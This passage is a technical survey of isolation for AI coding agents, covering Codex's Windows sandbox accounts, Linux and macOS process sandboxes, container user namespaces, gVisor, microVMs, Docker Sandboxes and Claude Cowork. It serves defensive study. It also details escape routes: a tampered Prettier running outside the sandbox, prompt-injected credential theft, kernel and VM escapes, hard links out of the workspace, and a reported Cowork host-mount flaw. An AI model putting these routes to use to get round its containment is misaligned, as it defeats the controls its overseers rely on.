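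Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents using it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes.

### How Codex uses separate accounts on Windows

A second account is awkward on a developer's own computer because the agent has to work on the developer's files with the developer's tools. OpenAI's engineers first tried to do without one on Windows. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why they changed their minds. OpenAI published it on 13 May 2026, according to Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026).

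When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without restrictions. He considered three existing Windows features. AppContainer isolates programs well, but it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, and Codex may start any compiler, shell or package manager. Windows Sandbox is a disposable VM, so it lacks the user's own files and tools, and Windows Home does not include it. Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To use them, Codex would have had to mark the workspace as low integrity, which would have opened it to every other low-integrity process on the machine.

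The first design instead used Windows's ordinary file permissions. Windows identifies each user, group and login session by a security identifier, or SID, much as Linux uses UIDs and group numbers. Each file has an access control list (ACL), which states what particular SIDs may do to it. Each process has a token that records its identity and rights. Software can also create a synthetic SID, which belongs to no real user but can appear in ACLs. Codex set up and used its sandbox as follows:

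1. It created a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write`.
2. It gave this SID permission to write, execute and delete in the working directory and any other folder that the user had made writable.
3. It denied the SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the working directory.
4. It started each command with a write-restricted token. This kind of token carries an additional list of SIDs, which here contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, the group for all users.

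Windows lets such a command write to a file only if both the user's account and at least one SID on the token's additional list have permission to write to it. The list can therefore only take rights away from the command. The command can write to a source file in the workspace because both have permission. It normally can't write to a letter in the developer's Documents folder, because the letter's ACL grants nothing to the SIDs on the list. It also can't write to a file that only administrators may change, because the user's account lacks permission.

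The second check doesn't block writes to a folder that already lets Everyone write, because Everyone is on the token's list. OpenAI's guide for Codex users, *Windows*, says that the sandbox can't fully protect such folders and that Codex warns about them.

The read-only areas protect files that could affect what happens outside the sandbox. `.git/hooks` holds scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before it records a change, and `.codex` holds Codex's own settings. A command that could edit these files could loosen its own limits or arrange for code to run later with the developer's full rights. But a list of read-only areas covers only the dangerous files its author thought of. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that alters the project's copy of Prettier, a program for formatting code. Git often ignores the folder that contains it, so the developer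 may not see the change. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever they save a file, the altered code then runs outside the sandbox.

#### Why the network block needed new accounts

The first design tried to block the network through environment variables, named settings that a process normally inherits from the process that started it. Codex set `HTTPS_PROXY` to `http://127.0.0.1:9`, a dead address, so web requests failed in programs that used the setting. It also replaced Git's remote-login command with one that always failed, and put dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` where the shell would find them before the real ones.

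Blocking network access through environment variables stopped many ordinary tools, but programs don't have to read those variables. Malicious code could ignore them and open a connection directly, and so could harmless programs with their own networking code. Wiesen calls the block "advisory" and considered it too weak to keep.

The sandboxed commands needed their own account because Windows Firewall could not otherwise single them out to block them. The firewall cannot match a rule to a synthetic SID on a token's additional list. A rule for the developer's account would also have blocked the developer's browser. A rule for `codex.exe` would have missed the Git and Python processes that Codex started, and a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the machine.

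The current design creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Firewall rules block all outgoing connections from the offline account only, so Codex controls a command's network access by choosing which account runs it. Commands still get a write-restricted token with the same kind of list. An administrator must approve creating the accounts and rules during setup, and OpenAI keeps the first design as a weaker fallback for computers where company policy forbids this.

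A new Windows account normally cannot read another user's profile folder, which would keep many of the developer's secrets from the agent. Codex's setup removes much of this protection by giving its sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile and common program folders, because development tools need files there. The `runner` account keeps the token unreadable, whereas a command running as `CodexSandboxOffline` may be able to read a key but cannot send it over the network. A command running as `CodexSandboxOnline` may be able to read a key and send it.

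#### Why Codex needs a command runner

`codex.exe` runs as the developer. Wiesen first planned to have it log in as the sandbox user, create a restricted token for that user and start the command with that token, all by itself. Windows allowed the first two steps, but `codex.exe` could not reliably start a process under another user's restricted token.

OpenAI therefore added a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, which `codex.exe` starts as the sandbox user with an ordinary token. The runner then makes a restricted copy of its own token and starts the requested command with that copy. The launcher in the running example exists for a similar reason. However, Codex stores the sandbox accounts' login details, encrypted, where those accounts can't access them, so `codex.exe` can always start programs as either user, whereas `svc` depends on the launcher.

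### Restricting a process without changing its user

On Linux and macOS, Codex and Claude Code run commands under the developer's own account and have the kernel restrict each process. Three mechanisms are common:

- Bubblewrap, a small Linux program, starts a command in new namespaces. The command sees only the directories that the caller lists, each either read-only or writable. The result resembles a container but needs no image or daemon.
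- Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process give up access to parts of the file system. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove them, and the programs it starts inherit them.
- Seatbelt, part of macOS, applies a file of rules to a process. Codex can generate different rules as needed, whereas changing the Windows sandbox may mean rewriting the ACLs of a large workspace.

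As with the write-restricted token, these limits apply in addition to the usual permissions, so a command can write to a file only if both the developer's account and the sandbox allow it.

Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents. Claude Code and VS Code Copilot offered bubblewrap as an option. Codex CLI and Cursor turned on a Landlock sandbox by default but could ask the user to rerun a failed command without it. Gemini CLI offered Docker, and OpenCode had no sandbox. According to OpenAI, Codex has used bubblewrap on Linux since version 0.115.

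By default, the products don't use these mechanisms to hide a developer's secrets. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that sandboxed commands can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories, and that `~/.ssh` and the file with the user's Amazon cloud keys are readable unless the user explicitly blocks them. OpenAI also allows broad read access, because compilers and build tools depend on files outside the project.

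On Linux, the filter that stops Claude Code's sandboxed commands from using local sockets is optional. Without that filter, a command that can see the Docker socket may be able to use it, because the command still has the developer's group memberships.

A same-user sandbox also has to work every time. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, although administrators can configure it not to start. Zhong and colleagues counted 41 reports in which a sandbox was poorly suited to the work, either because it blocked tests, builds or graphics hardware or because it left valuable files exposed inside its limits. In some cases, users disabled the sandbox after repeated requests to rerun commands outside it.

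### A dedicated account or bubblewrap?

Patrick McCanna first advised readers of his blog to run Claude Code under a dedicated Linux account, mainly to keep it away from `.env` files, which often hold a project's keys. A week later, in *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access*, he recommended bubblewrap instead, for two main reasons. With a dedicated account, the user must constantly adjust ACLs so that the agent can edit the project but not read its secrets, and McCanna expects people to abandon a safeguard that causes this much friction. A separate account also does nothing to limit the agent's network access.

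He also prefers to wrap the whole agent in bubblewrap himself instead of using the version built into Claude Code, because a bug in Claude Code might leave the built-in limits off. His own wrapper works with any agent. He concedes that users who write their own rules may make subtle mistakes that Anthropic's specialists would avoid.

His first objection is convincing for a developer on a laptop. The developer and the agent edit the same files, and with two accounts each keeps creating files that the other may not be able to change. Codex's setup shows how much work it takes to let a second account use a developer's tools. The objection is weaker for a service like the one in the running example, where nobody edits `/srv/work/7` by hand and the administrator can set the permissions once.

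Bubblewrap does not remove all of this work. McCanna's sample command hides three `.env` files by mounting an empty device over each one, so it must name each file exactly. If the project also contains `.env.staging`, the agent can read it. Outside the project, bubblewrap has the better default, because the agent can see only the directories that the command lists. The `runner` account can read any file whose permissions allow all users to read it.

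The objection about the network is weaker because it also applies to McCanna's own command. The command includes `--share-net`, which leaves Claude Code on the host's network so that the agent loop can contact the model. It also mounts `~/.claude`, where Claude Code keeps its login credentials. A prompt injection could therefore make the agent send those credentials to an attacker, but not the SSH keys, because the command doesn't mount them. Bubblewrap can cut off the network completely, but only if the agent loop runs outside it, as `svc` does in the running example.

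A separate account also lets a firewall restrict the agent's network access without affecting other users. Linux can filter outgoing traffic by the UID of the process that sent it, so an administrator could block only `runner`, much as Codex does with `CodexSandboxOffline`. McCanna mentions a firewall, but only as a restriction on the whole host.

A separate account also limits the damage when the sandbox is skipped or misconfigured. If a developer forgets the bubblewrap command, or approves a request to run outside the sandbox, the agent has all of the developer's rights, as in issue 10077. If an administrator accidentally starts a job as `runner` without its container, the job gains a network connection and sees more of the host, but it still cannot open the service's token or delete anyone's home directory. If bubblewrap mounts the developer's entire home directory by mistake, a process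 running as the developer can read all of it, while one running as `runner` can read only what the file permissions allow that account to read.

For a developer protecting personal files on a laptop, bubblewrap with a short list of readable directories is probably the better choice. It needs no new account, and files the agent creates belong to the developer. For a service that holds credentials and runs code unattended, a separate account is the safer starting point. `runner` can also use bubblewrap if the host allows ordinary users to create namespaces. The agent's code can then read a file only if the sandbox exposes it and `runner` has permission to open it. The container in the running example fills the same role as bubblewrap. Codex on Windows similarly combines its separate accounts with restricted tokens.

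In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, a common system for both approaches. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that it became generally available on 7 October 2026. The system's process containers restrict individual programs, using mechanisms based on AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Its session containers, available only on Windows, run the agent under a separate account. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that session isolation also separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. This matters for an agent that operates graphical programs, because a password on the clipboard may not be in any file that permissions could protect.

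Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that Codex supports the new system, although Wiesen had earlier rejected AppContainer because nobody could list an agent's needs in advance. Microsoft now offers two ways to build such a list for process containers on Windows. Both record forbidden operations, but Learning mode blocks them and Permissive mode lets them through. Permissive mode leaves the system's other protections in place, including ordinary file permissions, but an agent running under the developer's own account could still delete the developer's files.

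## Root inside a container and what it can do on the host

A container runs its programs as root unless the image or whoever starts the container specifies another user. That root user is also root on the host unless the container has its own user namespace.

### Container root without a user namespace

Docker supports user namespaces but leaves them off by default, so a command that runs as UID 0 in an ordinary container is also UID 0 to the host's kernel. An administrator can check this by running `cat /proc/self/uid_map` in the container. In an ordinary container, the output is `0 0 4294967295`, which means that every UID maps to itself.

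Container root is weaker than root on the host because Docker starts containers with a reduced set of capabilities. Red Hat lists 14 that Docker grants by default. The list omits `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which container root would need to mount file systems, and `CAP_SYS_MODULE`, which it would need to load code into the kernel. But it includes `CAP_CHOWN` and `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, which apply to every file that container root can see.

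Docker also applies seccomp, a kernel feature that filters a process's system calls. Docker says its default filter, an allowlist, disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls and is "moderately protective". According to Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp*, a stricter list would reduce application compatibility. Many hosts add mandatory access control through AppArmor or SELinux, which enforce an administrator's rules about what a program may access, even when it runs as root. Docker supplies an AppArmor template but notes that it overlaps greatly with the limits on capabilities.

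These restraints do little to protect a directory that the administrator has mounted with write access. Container root has the capability to ignore file permissions, and seccomp must allow ordinary calls to open and write files. SELinux can still refuse access, but users often add an option that relabels the mounted files so the container can use them.

Suppose an administrator mounts all of `/srv` instead of just `/srv/work/7` by mistake. In an ordinary container, the kernel treats code running as UID 991 as the host user `runner`, so the code still cannot open `/srv/agent/token`. Code running as UID 0 can read the token and rewrite the service's policy. It can also leave behind a set-user-ID program owned by root, which runs with its owner's rights no matter who on the host starts it. Mounting the directory read-only would prevent these changes but would not hide the token.

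OpenClaw tries to catch such mistakes by refusing to mount `/etc`, `/proc`, `/sys`, `/dev` and common credential directories such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. The list cannot include every directory where an administrator might keep a secret, and it probably omits `/srv/agent`.

### How a user namespace translates UIDs

*user_namespaces(7)*, the Linux manual page on the subject, defines each line of a user namespace's UID map by three numbers: the first UID inside (C), the first UID outside (H) and the length of the range (L). A container UID c in that range, from C to C + L − 1, becomes this UID on the host:

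host UID = H + (c − C)

The kernel uses host UIDs to check file permissions and to record who owns a new file. When a program in the container looks up a file's owner, the kernel translates the host UID into the container's UID. If the owner has no UID in the container, the program normally gets 65534, which most systems display as `nobody`. A process can write the map only once, so the agent's code cannot change it later.

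An ordinary user also cannot choose the map freely. Without `CAP_SETUID` outside the namespace, a process may write only one line, which maps its own UID. To map more UIDs, it needs the helper `newuidmap`, which has that capability and follows the administrator's allocations in `/etc/subuid`. Each line of that file gives a user, a starting UID and a count, according to shadow-utils' *subuid(5)*. The line for `runner` is `runner:100000:65536`. Group numbers work the same way, with allocations in `/etc/subgid`.

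Docker can use this range in two ways. With `userns-remap`, which leaves the daemon running as root, the map has one line if the administrator selects `runner` as the remap user:

```text
0 100000 65536
```

Container root becomes 100000 + (0 − 0) = 100000, and container UID 1000 becomes 100000 + (1000 − 0) = 101000.

In rootless mode, with `runner` running the daemon, the map has two lines:

```text
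0 991 1
1 100000 65536
```

The first line maps container root to 991 + (0 − 0) = 991, the UID of `runner`. The second line maps container UID 1000 to 100000 + (1000 − 1) = 100999. Docker's *UID/GID mapping* gives formulas with the same results.

| UID in the container | Host UID, ordinary container | Host UID, `userns-remap` | Host UID, rootless under `runner` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100000 | 991 |
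| 1 | 1 | 100001 | 100000 |
| 991 | 991 | 100991 | 100990 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 101000 | 100999 |

Because the last two columns differ by one, files in a mounted directory can end up with the wrong owner when an administrator switches from remapping to rootless mode. A file that container UID 1000 created under remapping belongs to host UID 101000, which is UID 1001 in a rootless container.

User 991 is a greater problem for the running example. In an ordinary container, an image user with that number is `runner` on the host and can edit `/srv/work/7`. With either kind of user namespace, the same image user becomes a host user that neither owns the workspace nor belongs to its group. Because the workspace's mode is 750, the agent can't even list the files. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* warns that administrators have to arrange the ownership of mounted files in advance.

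### What container root gains and loses

Under `userns-remap`, a process that escapes the container as UID 100000 is not root and does not match any account on the host. It still has access to files that any user can read, so Docker's statement that it has no privileges on the host is slightly too strong.

Container root still has some of root's power inside the container, but its capabilities apply to a file only if the file's owner and group are both mapped (`CAP_FOWNER`, which allows operations normally reserved for a file's owner, requires only the owner to be mapped). In a rootless container under `runner`, root can therefore use `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` to open a private file that container UID 1000 created, because the file's owner and group are both mapped. It cannot open the service's token this way, because the token's owner and group, both `svc`, are unmapped. It can edit `/srv/work/7`,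 whose group is also unmapped, only because it is `runner` on the host and the owner's permission bits allow it.

Some operations affect the whole machine, such as setting the clock, loading a kernel module, creating a device or mounting a file system from a disk. The kernel allows them only to a process with the necessary capability in the host's initial user namespace. Root in a container with its own user namespace therefore cannot do them, even if it has every capability in that namespace.

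This protection depends on how the administrator allocates UIDs. If two users' ranges overlap, one user's containers may be able to change files from the other user's containers. A range that includes a real account's UID is also dangerous. In *How does rootless Podman work?*, Walsh explains that if his range starts at 100000 and a colleague has UID 100001, he can become that colleague and potentially read and change their files. Similarly, if `runner`'s range included 990, code in its containers could become `svc`.

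Docker also cannot use remapping for a container that shares the host's network or process list. A caller can avoid these limits by starting the container with `--userns=host`, but root in that container is then UID 0 on the host again. The launcher in the running example should therefore not let the caller set this option or the mounts.

### Why the launching account matters

Code in a rootless container can still have the rights of the user who started the container. According to Podman's documentation for its user namespace options (*userns.container.md*), processes in the default mode have the same privileges on the host as any other process the calling user starts. Mounts limit which files the container can see, but container root has all of the launching account's access to those files.

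If `svc` started the rootless container, the first line of the map would be `0 990 1`, and root in the container would be `svc` on the host. The agent's code would not have root on the host, but an accidental mount of `/srv/agent` would let it read the token, change the policy and erase the logs. A process that escaped the container as root could do the same without the mount. The separate `runner` account would give no protection, because the agent's code would not run under it.

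Starting the container from the `runner` account avoids this. If the same accident happened, container root would be UID 991 on the host, and the permissions on `/srv/agent` would deny it access.

### Podman's other mappings

Podman's `--userns` option can change the default mapping. Daniel Walsh, an engineer at Red Hat, compared four settings by mounting a file from his home directory into a container and trying to update it with `touch`. The command succeeded in the default mode and with `keep-id`, but failed with "Permission denied" under `nomap` and `auto`, where the file appeared to belong to `nobody`.

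**`keep-id`** gives the launching user the same UID inside the container as outside. If `runner` starts the container, UID 991 inside is UID 991 on the host, and Podman runs the container as that user by default. This fixes the problem with image user 991. If the image's programs expect UID 1000, `keep-id:uid=1000,gid=1000` maps `runner` to that UID. With either mapping, the agent's files belong to `runner`, and its code runs without container root's capabilities. But the code still has the launching account's access to mounted files, so `keep-id` would not protect the token in a container that `svc` started.

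**`nomap`** does not map the launching user into the container. Container root becomes the first subordinate UID (100000 for `runner`), and the code can use a mounted file belonging to `runner` only if the file's permissions give access to everyone. If `svc` had to start containers, this mode would keep their code from opening the token even if the directory were mounted. But the program that sets up the container would still run as `svc`, so a flaw in it could expose the token. Starting containers from `runner` protects the token in that case too.

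**`auto`** also leaves the launching user out of the mapping and gives each container its own UIDs. In Walsh's test, two containers received non-overlapping sets of 1,024 UIDs. With `runner`'s range, the first would get 100000 to 101023 and the second 101024 to 102047. Two jobs would then run as different users on the host, which isn't possible with the single account `runner`. The range has room for 64 containers of this size.

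Walsh's first attempt to use `auto` failed because existing containers had taken the whole UID range. According to Podman's documentation, `auto` does not work while containers started with `nomap`, or with `keep-id` and no size limit, still exist. An administrator who wants separate UIDs for each job should therefore start every job with `auto`.

Both `nomap` and `auto` make the workspace harder to share. Podman's `U` option changes the owner of mounted files to match the container's user, and Walsh's update succeeded under `nomap` when he used it. His file then belonged to UID 100000 on the host, and he warns that such files can become difficult to manage. In the running example, the option could change the owner of `test_parser.py`, which belongs to `runner` and its group. It could not change the owner of `/srv/work/7` itself under the manual's rule for capabilities, because the directory's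 group, `svc`, has no mapping. The administrator would have to set the directory's ownership separately, and afterwards `runner` could not simply delete files owned by the mapped UIDs.

If all of a service's jobs belong to one user, `keep-id` from `runner` is probably the best choice because it is simple and leaves the files with an ordinary owner. The separate UIDs of `auto` are worth the extra administration when jobs come from people who don't trust one another.

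### Reducing privileges inside the container

An administrator can further restrict the agent's code with four settings, whether or not the container has a user namespace. Each setting also stops some ordinary tasks from working.

| Setting | What it removes | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all capabilities | Root's power to ignore permissions, change owners, switch users and send forged network packets | Installing system packages, changing a file's owner, servers that start as root and then switch user |
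| No-new-privileges | The extra rights a program can confer when it starts | `sudo`, `su` and rootless container tools inside the container |
| Read-only root file system | Changes to the image's programs, libraries and settings | Installing system packages, programs that write temporary files or caches outside a writable mount |
| Non-root image user | Root's ownership of files and, normally, all capabilities | Installing system packages, editing root's files |

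The Docker benchmark in Tenable's *CIS Docker v1.3.1 L1 Docker Linux.audit* gives a command that drops every capability and adds back only those the container needs. According to the benchmark, kernel settings can permit `ping` and servers on low-numbered ports without the corresponding capabilities. Installing system packages without capabilities is harder, because a package manager may have to write to directories owned by root, assign files to several owners and switch to a less privileged user for downloads.

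Dropping capabilities does not change a process's UID. In an ordinary container, a process with UID 0 and no capabilities still owns root's files, so it can edit a mounted configuration file that gives write permission to its owner. Setting a non-root user in the image prevents this, and Docker calls running applications as unprivileged users the best way to prevent privilege escalation from within a container. The administrator has to choose that user's UID carefully. Many images use 1000, which in an ordinary container is also UID 1000 on the host, often the first account created for a person on a Linux machine. The running example therefore uses 991.

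A non-root process may be able to become root again by starting a set-user-ID program such as `su`. According to Red Hat, this cannot restore capabilities that Docker removed before the container started. It can still change the process's UID to 0. In a rootless container under `runner`, code that began as container UID 1000 would go from host UID 100999 to 991 and gain access to everything `runner` owns that is visible inside the container.

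The no-new-privileges flag stops a process from gaining privileges by starting another program. Once the flag is set, the kernel ignores the set-user-ID bit and any capabilities attached to the program file. Child processes inherit the flag, and no process can clear it. The flag does not remove privileges the process already has, so a container that starts as root remains root.

A read-only root file system mainly protects later commands. Without it, a malicious test that runs as root could replace the container's `git` program, and the next `git` command in that container would run the altered version. Bind mounts have their own read or write mode regardless of this setting, so the agent can still edit the workspace. Programs that need temporary files can use a small writable `/tmp` held in memory.

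All four settings are practical with a custom image that already contains the system packages. The agent can still install some Python packages into the workspace without root if it can download them or the administrator has supplied the files. If the agent must install system packages during a job, root in a user namespace is safer than root in an ordinary container because it doesn't carry root privileges over the host's files.

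### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces reduce what container root can do, but they also give ordinary users access to more of the kernel. Since Linux 3.8, an unprivileged process has been able to create a user namespace and receive a full set of capabilities inside it. It can then create other namespaces and mount several types of file system, including, since Linux 5.11, overlayfs, which combines directories into layers. Previously, only root could use many of these features. Any local user may now be able to reach a flaw in the kernel code behind them.

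The manual page describes two security bugs caused by the interaction of user namespaces with older rules. Until Linux 3.19, ordinary users could leave a group to gain access to files that were closed to that group but open to everyone else. The other bug, fixed in Linux 5.12, let a UID 0 process attach capabilities to program files even if it lacked the capability required to do so. The first bug is more relevant to agents because any unprivileged code could have exploited it.

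The manual also gives the main argument in favour. Linux had reserved many features for root because they could confuse set-user-ID programs that run as root. According to the manual, these features are generally safe to offer inside a user namespace, because a process there cannot gain more privilege than the namespace's own root has. This is a good argument about the intended rules, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel's code may not be bound by them.

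Some Linux distributions restrict the creation of user namespaces by unprivileged processes. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, Ubuntu 24.04 and later block it unless an AppArmor profile allows it for the program. Docker's instructions for Arch Linux tell users to turn on a kernel setting that permits it. An administrator who blocks ordinary users from creating namespaces can still use `userns-remap`, because its root daemon creates them. The daemon still runs as root on the host, so the risk from its socket remains.

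In the running example, the administrator can either use a root daemon or let one account, `runner`, create namespaces. Letting `runner` create them seems better if the administrator also keeps the agent's code from creating more. `runner`'s container software needs to create namespaces to start a job, but a test run normally does not. A seccomp filter can block the relevant system calls inside the container, and dropping capabilities keeps container root from using most of the privileged features in the namespace it already has. With these restrictions, tools that build their own sandboxes, including bubblewrap and some browsers, may fail inside the container.

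Rootless Docker also cannot use AppArmor to restrict its containers. On Ubuntu, the host can still use AppArmor to control which programs may create namespaces. Docker's Debian package works with a profile that Ubuntu supplies, but Docker's separate installation script puts the program in the user's home directory and requires a manually added profile for that path. If `runner` can write to that directory, its code could replace the approved program with another, which would then have the same permission. The administrator should therefore install the container software where only root can change it.

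## Shared kernels and virtual machines

Every protection in the running example so far depends on the host's kernel, which keeps each process's UID and each user namespace's map in its own memory. If a flaw lets code in job 7 write to that memory, the code can change its UID from 991 to 0 and open `/srv/agent/token`, whatever the file's permissions.

`svc` and `runner` share a kernel, so they are only as separate as that kernel keeps them. Podala Narasimha (2026) argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that generated code needs more than a standard container because a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Two common ways to add a layer between the agent's code and the host's kernel are gVisor, which handles most system calls in a user-space program, and a VM, which gives the code its own kernel.

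### Three boundaries and how each one fails

In an ordinary container, the agent's code makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, and Docker's default filter allows most of them. One exploitable flaw in the kernel code that handles those calls can give an attacker root on the host. It can also expose every other container there because, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug affects all the containers that share the kernel.

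gVisor puts a program called the Sentry in between. When code in the container tries to open a file or start a process, the Sentry receives the call and does most of the work itself, much as a kernel would. A second program, the Gofer, handles requests for files on the host. The host's kernel then receives only the smaller set of calls that these two programs need. An attacker normally has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that the remaining calls can reach.

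*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor below a VM because the host still handles some system calls. The Sentry can also have bugs, and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites published vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. Anthropic uses gVisor to sandbox the code that Claude runs on the company's servers during claude.ai chats, and describes it as dependable.

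In a VM, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel can become root in the guest, but not on the host. To reach the host, the attacker needs either a resource that the host has shared with the guest or a flaw in the hypervisor or one of its virtual devices, such as a simulated disk. Firecracker, the hypervisor behind many microVMs, emulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. It also offers vsock, a direct connection between guest and host, which *Tracekit Box* uses to let the host choose exactly which channels the guest gets. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight VM, so people can keep using their container tools.

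Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents exploited misconfigurations and bugs to escape from VMs as well as containers. On Linux, the program that emulates a VM's devices usually runs as an ordinary host process under the UID of the account that started it. If `svc` starts the VM for job 7, an attacker who takes over that process can read the token. If `runner` starts it, the attacker also needs a flaw in the host's kernel to read the token. Keeping the two accounts separate is therefore still useful when the agent's code runs in a VM.

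### Start-up, memory and speed

Published start-up times for Firecracker differ by a factor of 24, mainly because researchers time different things. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives rough figures for starting a sandbox. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) measured the time until a small web server in the sandbox sent its first reply, including network set-up. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the complete start of a container whose image was already on the machine. The table gives their figures in that order.

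| Boundary | Sandbox start, rough | First web reply, median | Full container start, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | – | 3 ms | – |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | – | – |
| Docker container | 300 ms (rootless) | – | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 161 ms | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | – | – | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | 1,055 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | – | 69 ms | – |

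All three papers promote a competing system, so their authors had little reason to tune the others. The figures are still good enough to show that preparing a fresh microVM with everything a job needs takes a second or two.

That delay matters if the launcher starts a new VM for every command. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, some lasting only 50 milliseconds. If one VM runs all of job 7, the user waits only once, but a malicious test can tamper with later commands, as it can in a long-lived container.

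Restoring a VM from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running VM's memory, avoids most of the boot. But Segarra and colleagues warn that a snapshot shared between customers must not contain any customer's code or anything that such code has influenced. Each restored VM also has to refresh its source of random numbers, or two jobs could generate the same random key.

Fetching software can take much longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with the Python packages pandas, PyTorch and NLTK from an image that was not yet on the machine. Startup took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Keeping the image on the host removes that wait, whichever isolation boundary the administrator chooses, but nobody can predict every package an agent will need. Agents imported new packages after their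 first turn in 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined.

Memory limits how many VMs can run at once. Every VM needs memory for its own kernel and services, while containers share the host's kernel (*Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines*, 2026). Segarra and colleagues replayed a recorded cloud workload at 43 requests a second, starting a new sandbox for each request. Freshly booted Firecracker VMs used up to 2,211 MiB in total, and those restored from a snapshot used up to 382 MiB. gVisor peaked at 151 MiB but could sustain only a fifth of the request rate, so its figure isn't comparable. These sandboxes only echoed a 32-byte message, and coding jobs need far more memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) ran agents in Firecracker VMs on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of memory, and one baseline succeeded in only 20% to 70% of attempts because memory ran out.

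Jobs can also slow each other down through the host's kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) traced slowdowns between ordinary containers to a shared lock in the kernel's memory allocator. Firecracker VMs took longer to obtain memory at startup, but afterwards their neighbours did not affect them.

gVisor is slower with files and network connections because its own programs handle them. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports about 20% to 40% more overhead on sequential file reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds more for each new TCP connection. It considers this acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That is fair for an agent that mostly waits for the model, but less so for one that spends ten minutes compiling.

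*Goldilocks Isolation* used a build of the Linux kernel as a heavier test. Edera, the VM system it presents, was 5% slower than Docker but 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. Kata's poor result is surprising because it was among the fastest at individual system calls. Slow file sharing between host and guest may explain it. For small web requests to a sandbox that was already running, Segarra and colleagues measured a median of 240 microseconds with Firecracker and 387 with gVisor. A VM can therefore be faster for a long job, despite its slower start. gVisor's practical advantage is that it doesn't need the processor's virtualisation features, which a rented server may not offer.

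### Docker Sandboxes and root in the guest

Docker Sandboxes run each coding agent in its own microVM. The agent has an ordinary account but can use `sudo` to become root in the guest at any time. Docker's *Isolation layers* states, "The hypervisor boundary is the isolation control, not in-VM privilege separation."

Docker gives the agent root inside a VM, so the agent can install system packages and change file owners, both of which are awkward in a locked-down container. Each VM also has its own Docker Engine, so the agent can build images and start containers without access to the host's Docker socket. If it starts a container that mounts `/`, the container gets the guest's files instead of the host's. Because root could switch off any control inside the guest, Docker enforces network rules on the host and keeps credentials there.

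The hypervisor does not protect what the user shares with the guest. By default, `sbx run` mounts the current directory with write access, and the agent's edits appear on the host immediately. If a file in the workspace is a hard link (a second name) for a file outside it, the agent can read and change that file too. Docker's file policies don't prevent this because they check only the path in the workspace.

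In Docker's clone mode, the guest has read-only access to the repository. The agent works on a private copy, and the user fetches its changes through Git. The agent can still read everything in the original repository, including `.env` files that Git ignores. Docker also offers a mode that shares no project directory.

The sandbox has other channels to the host besides the workspace. By default, code in the sandbox can use the user's SSH agent, the program that holds their login keys, to sign data or log in to a server, but it cannot copy the keys. It can also put text on the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting. As with Cowork, local MCP servers run outside the VM.

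### Claude Cowork and the contents of its guest

Anthropic's Claude Cowork also runs code in a VM but relies more than Docker Sandboxes on restrictions inside it. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms, two of which operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent became root in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection. According to The Hacker News, each session in the guest has its own disposable, unprivileged user and a seccomp filter. An agent with root access in Cowork has therefore got past some of the protection, whereas Docker Sandboxes normally allows root access.

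Users can give Cowork read-only access to a folder, read-write access, or read-write access without deletion. Anthropic says that if the VM can't start, shell commands return "workspace unavailable" while Cowork's file and web tools keep working, because the agent loop runs outside the VM. Commands therefore fail instead of running unprotected on the host. This applies to local sessions, but the latest version runs sessions on Anthropic's servers by default.

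In July 2026, The Hacker News reported that researchers claimed Cowork's virtual machine on macOS mounted the host's whole file system with write access, and that the only barrier to using it was the need for root in the guest. According to the article, Anthropic had closed the researchers' report as informative. If the researchers are right, ordinary processes in the guest were limited to the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder, but root was not.

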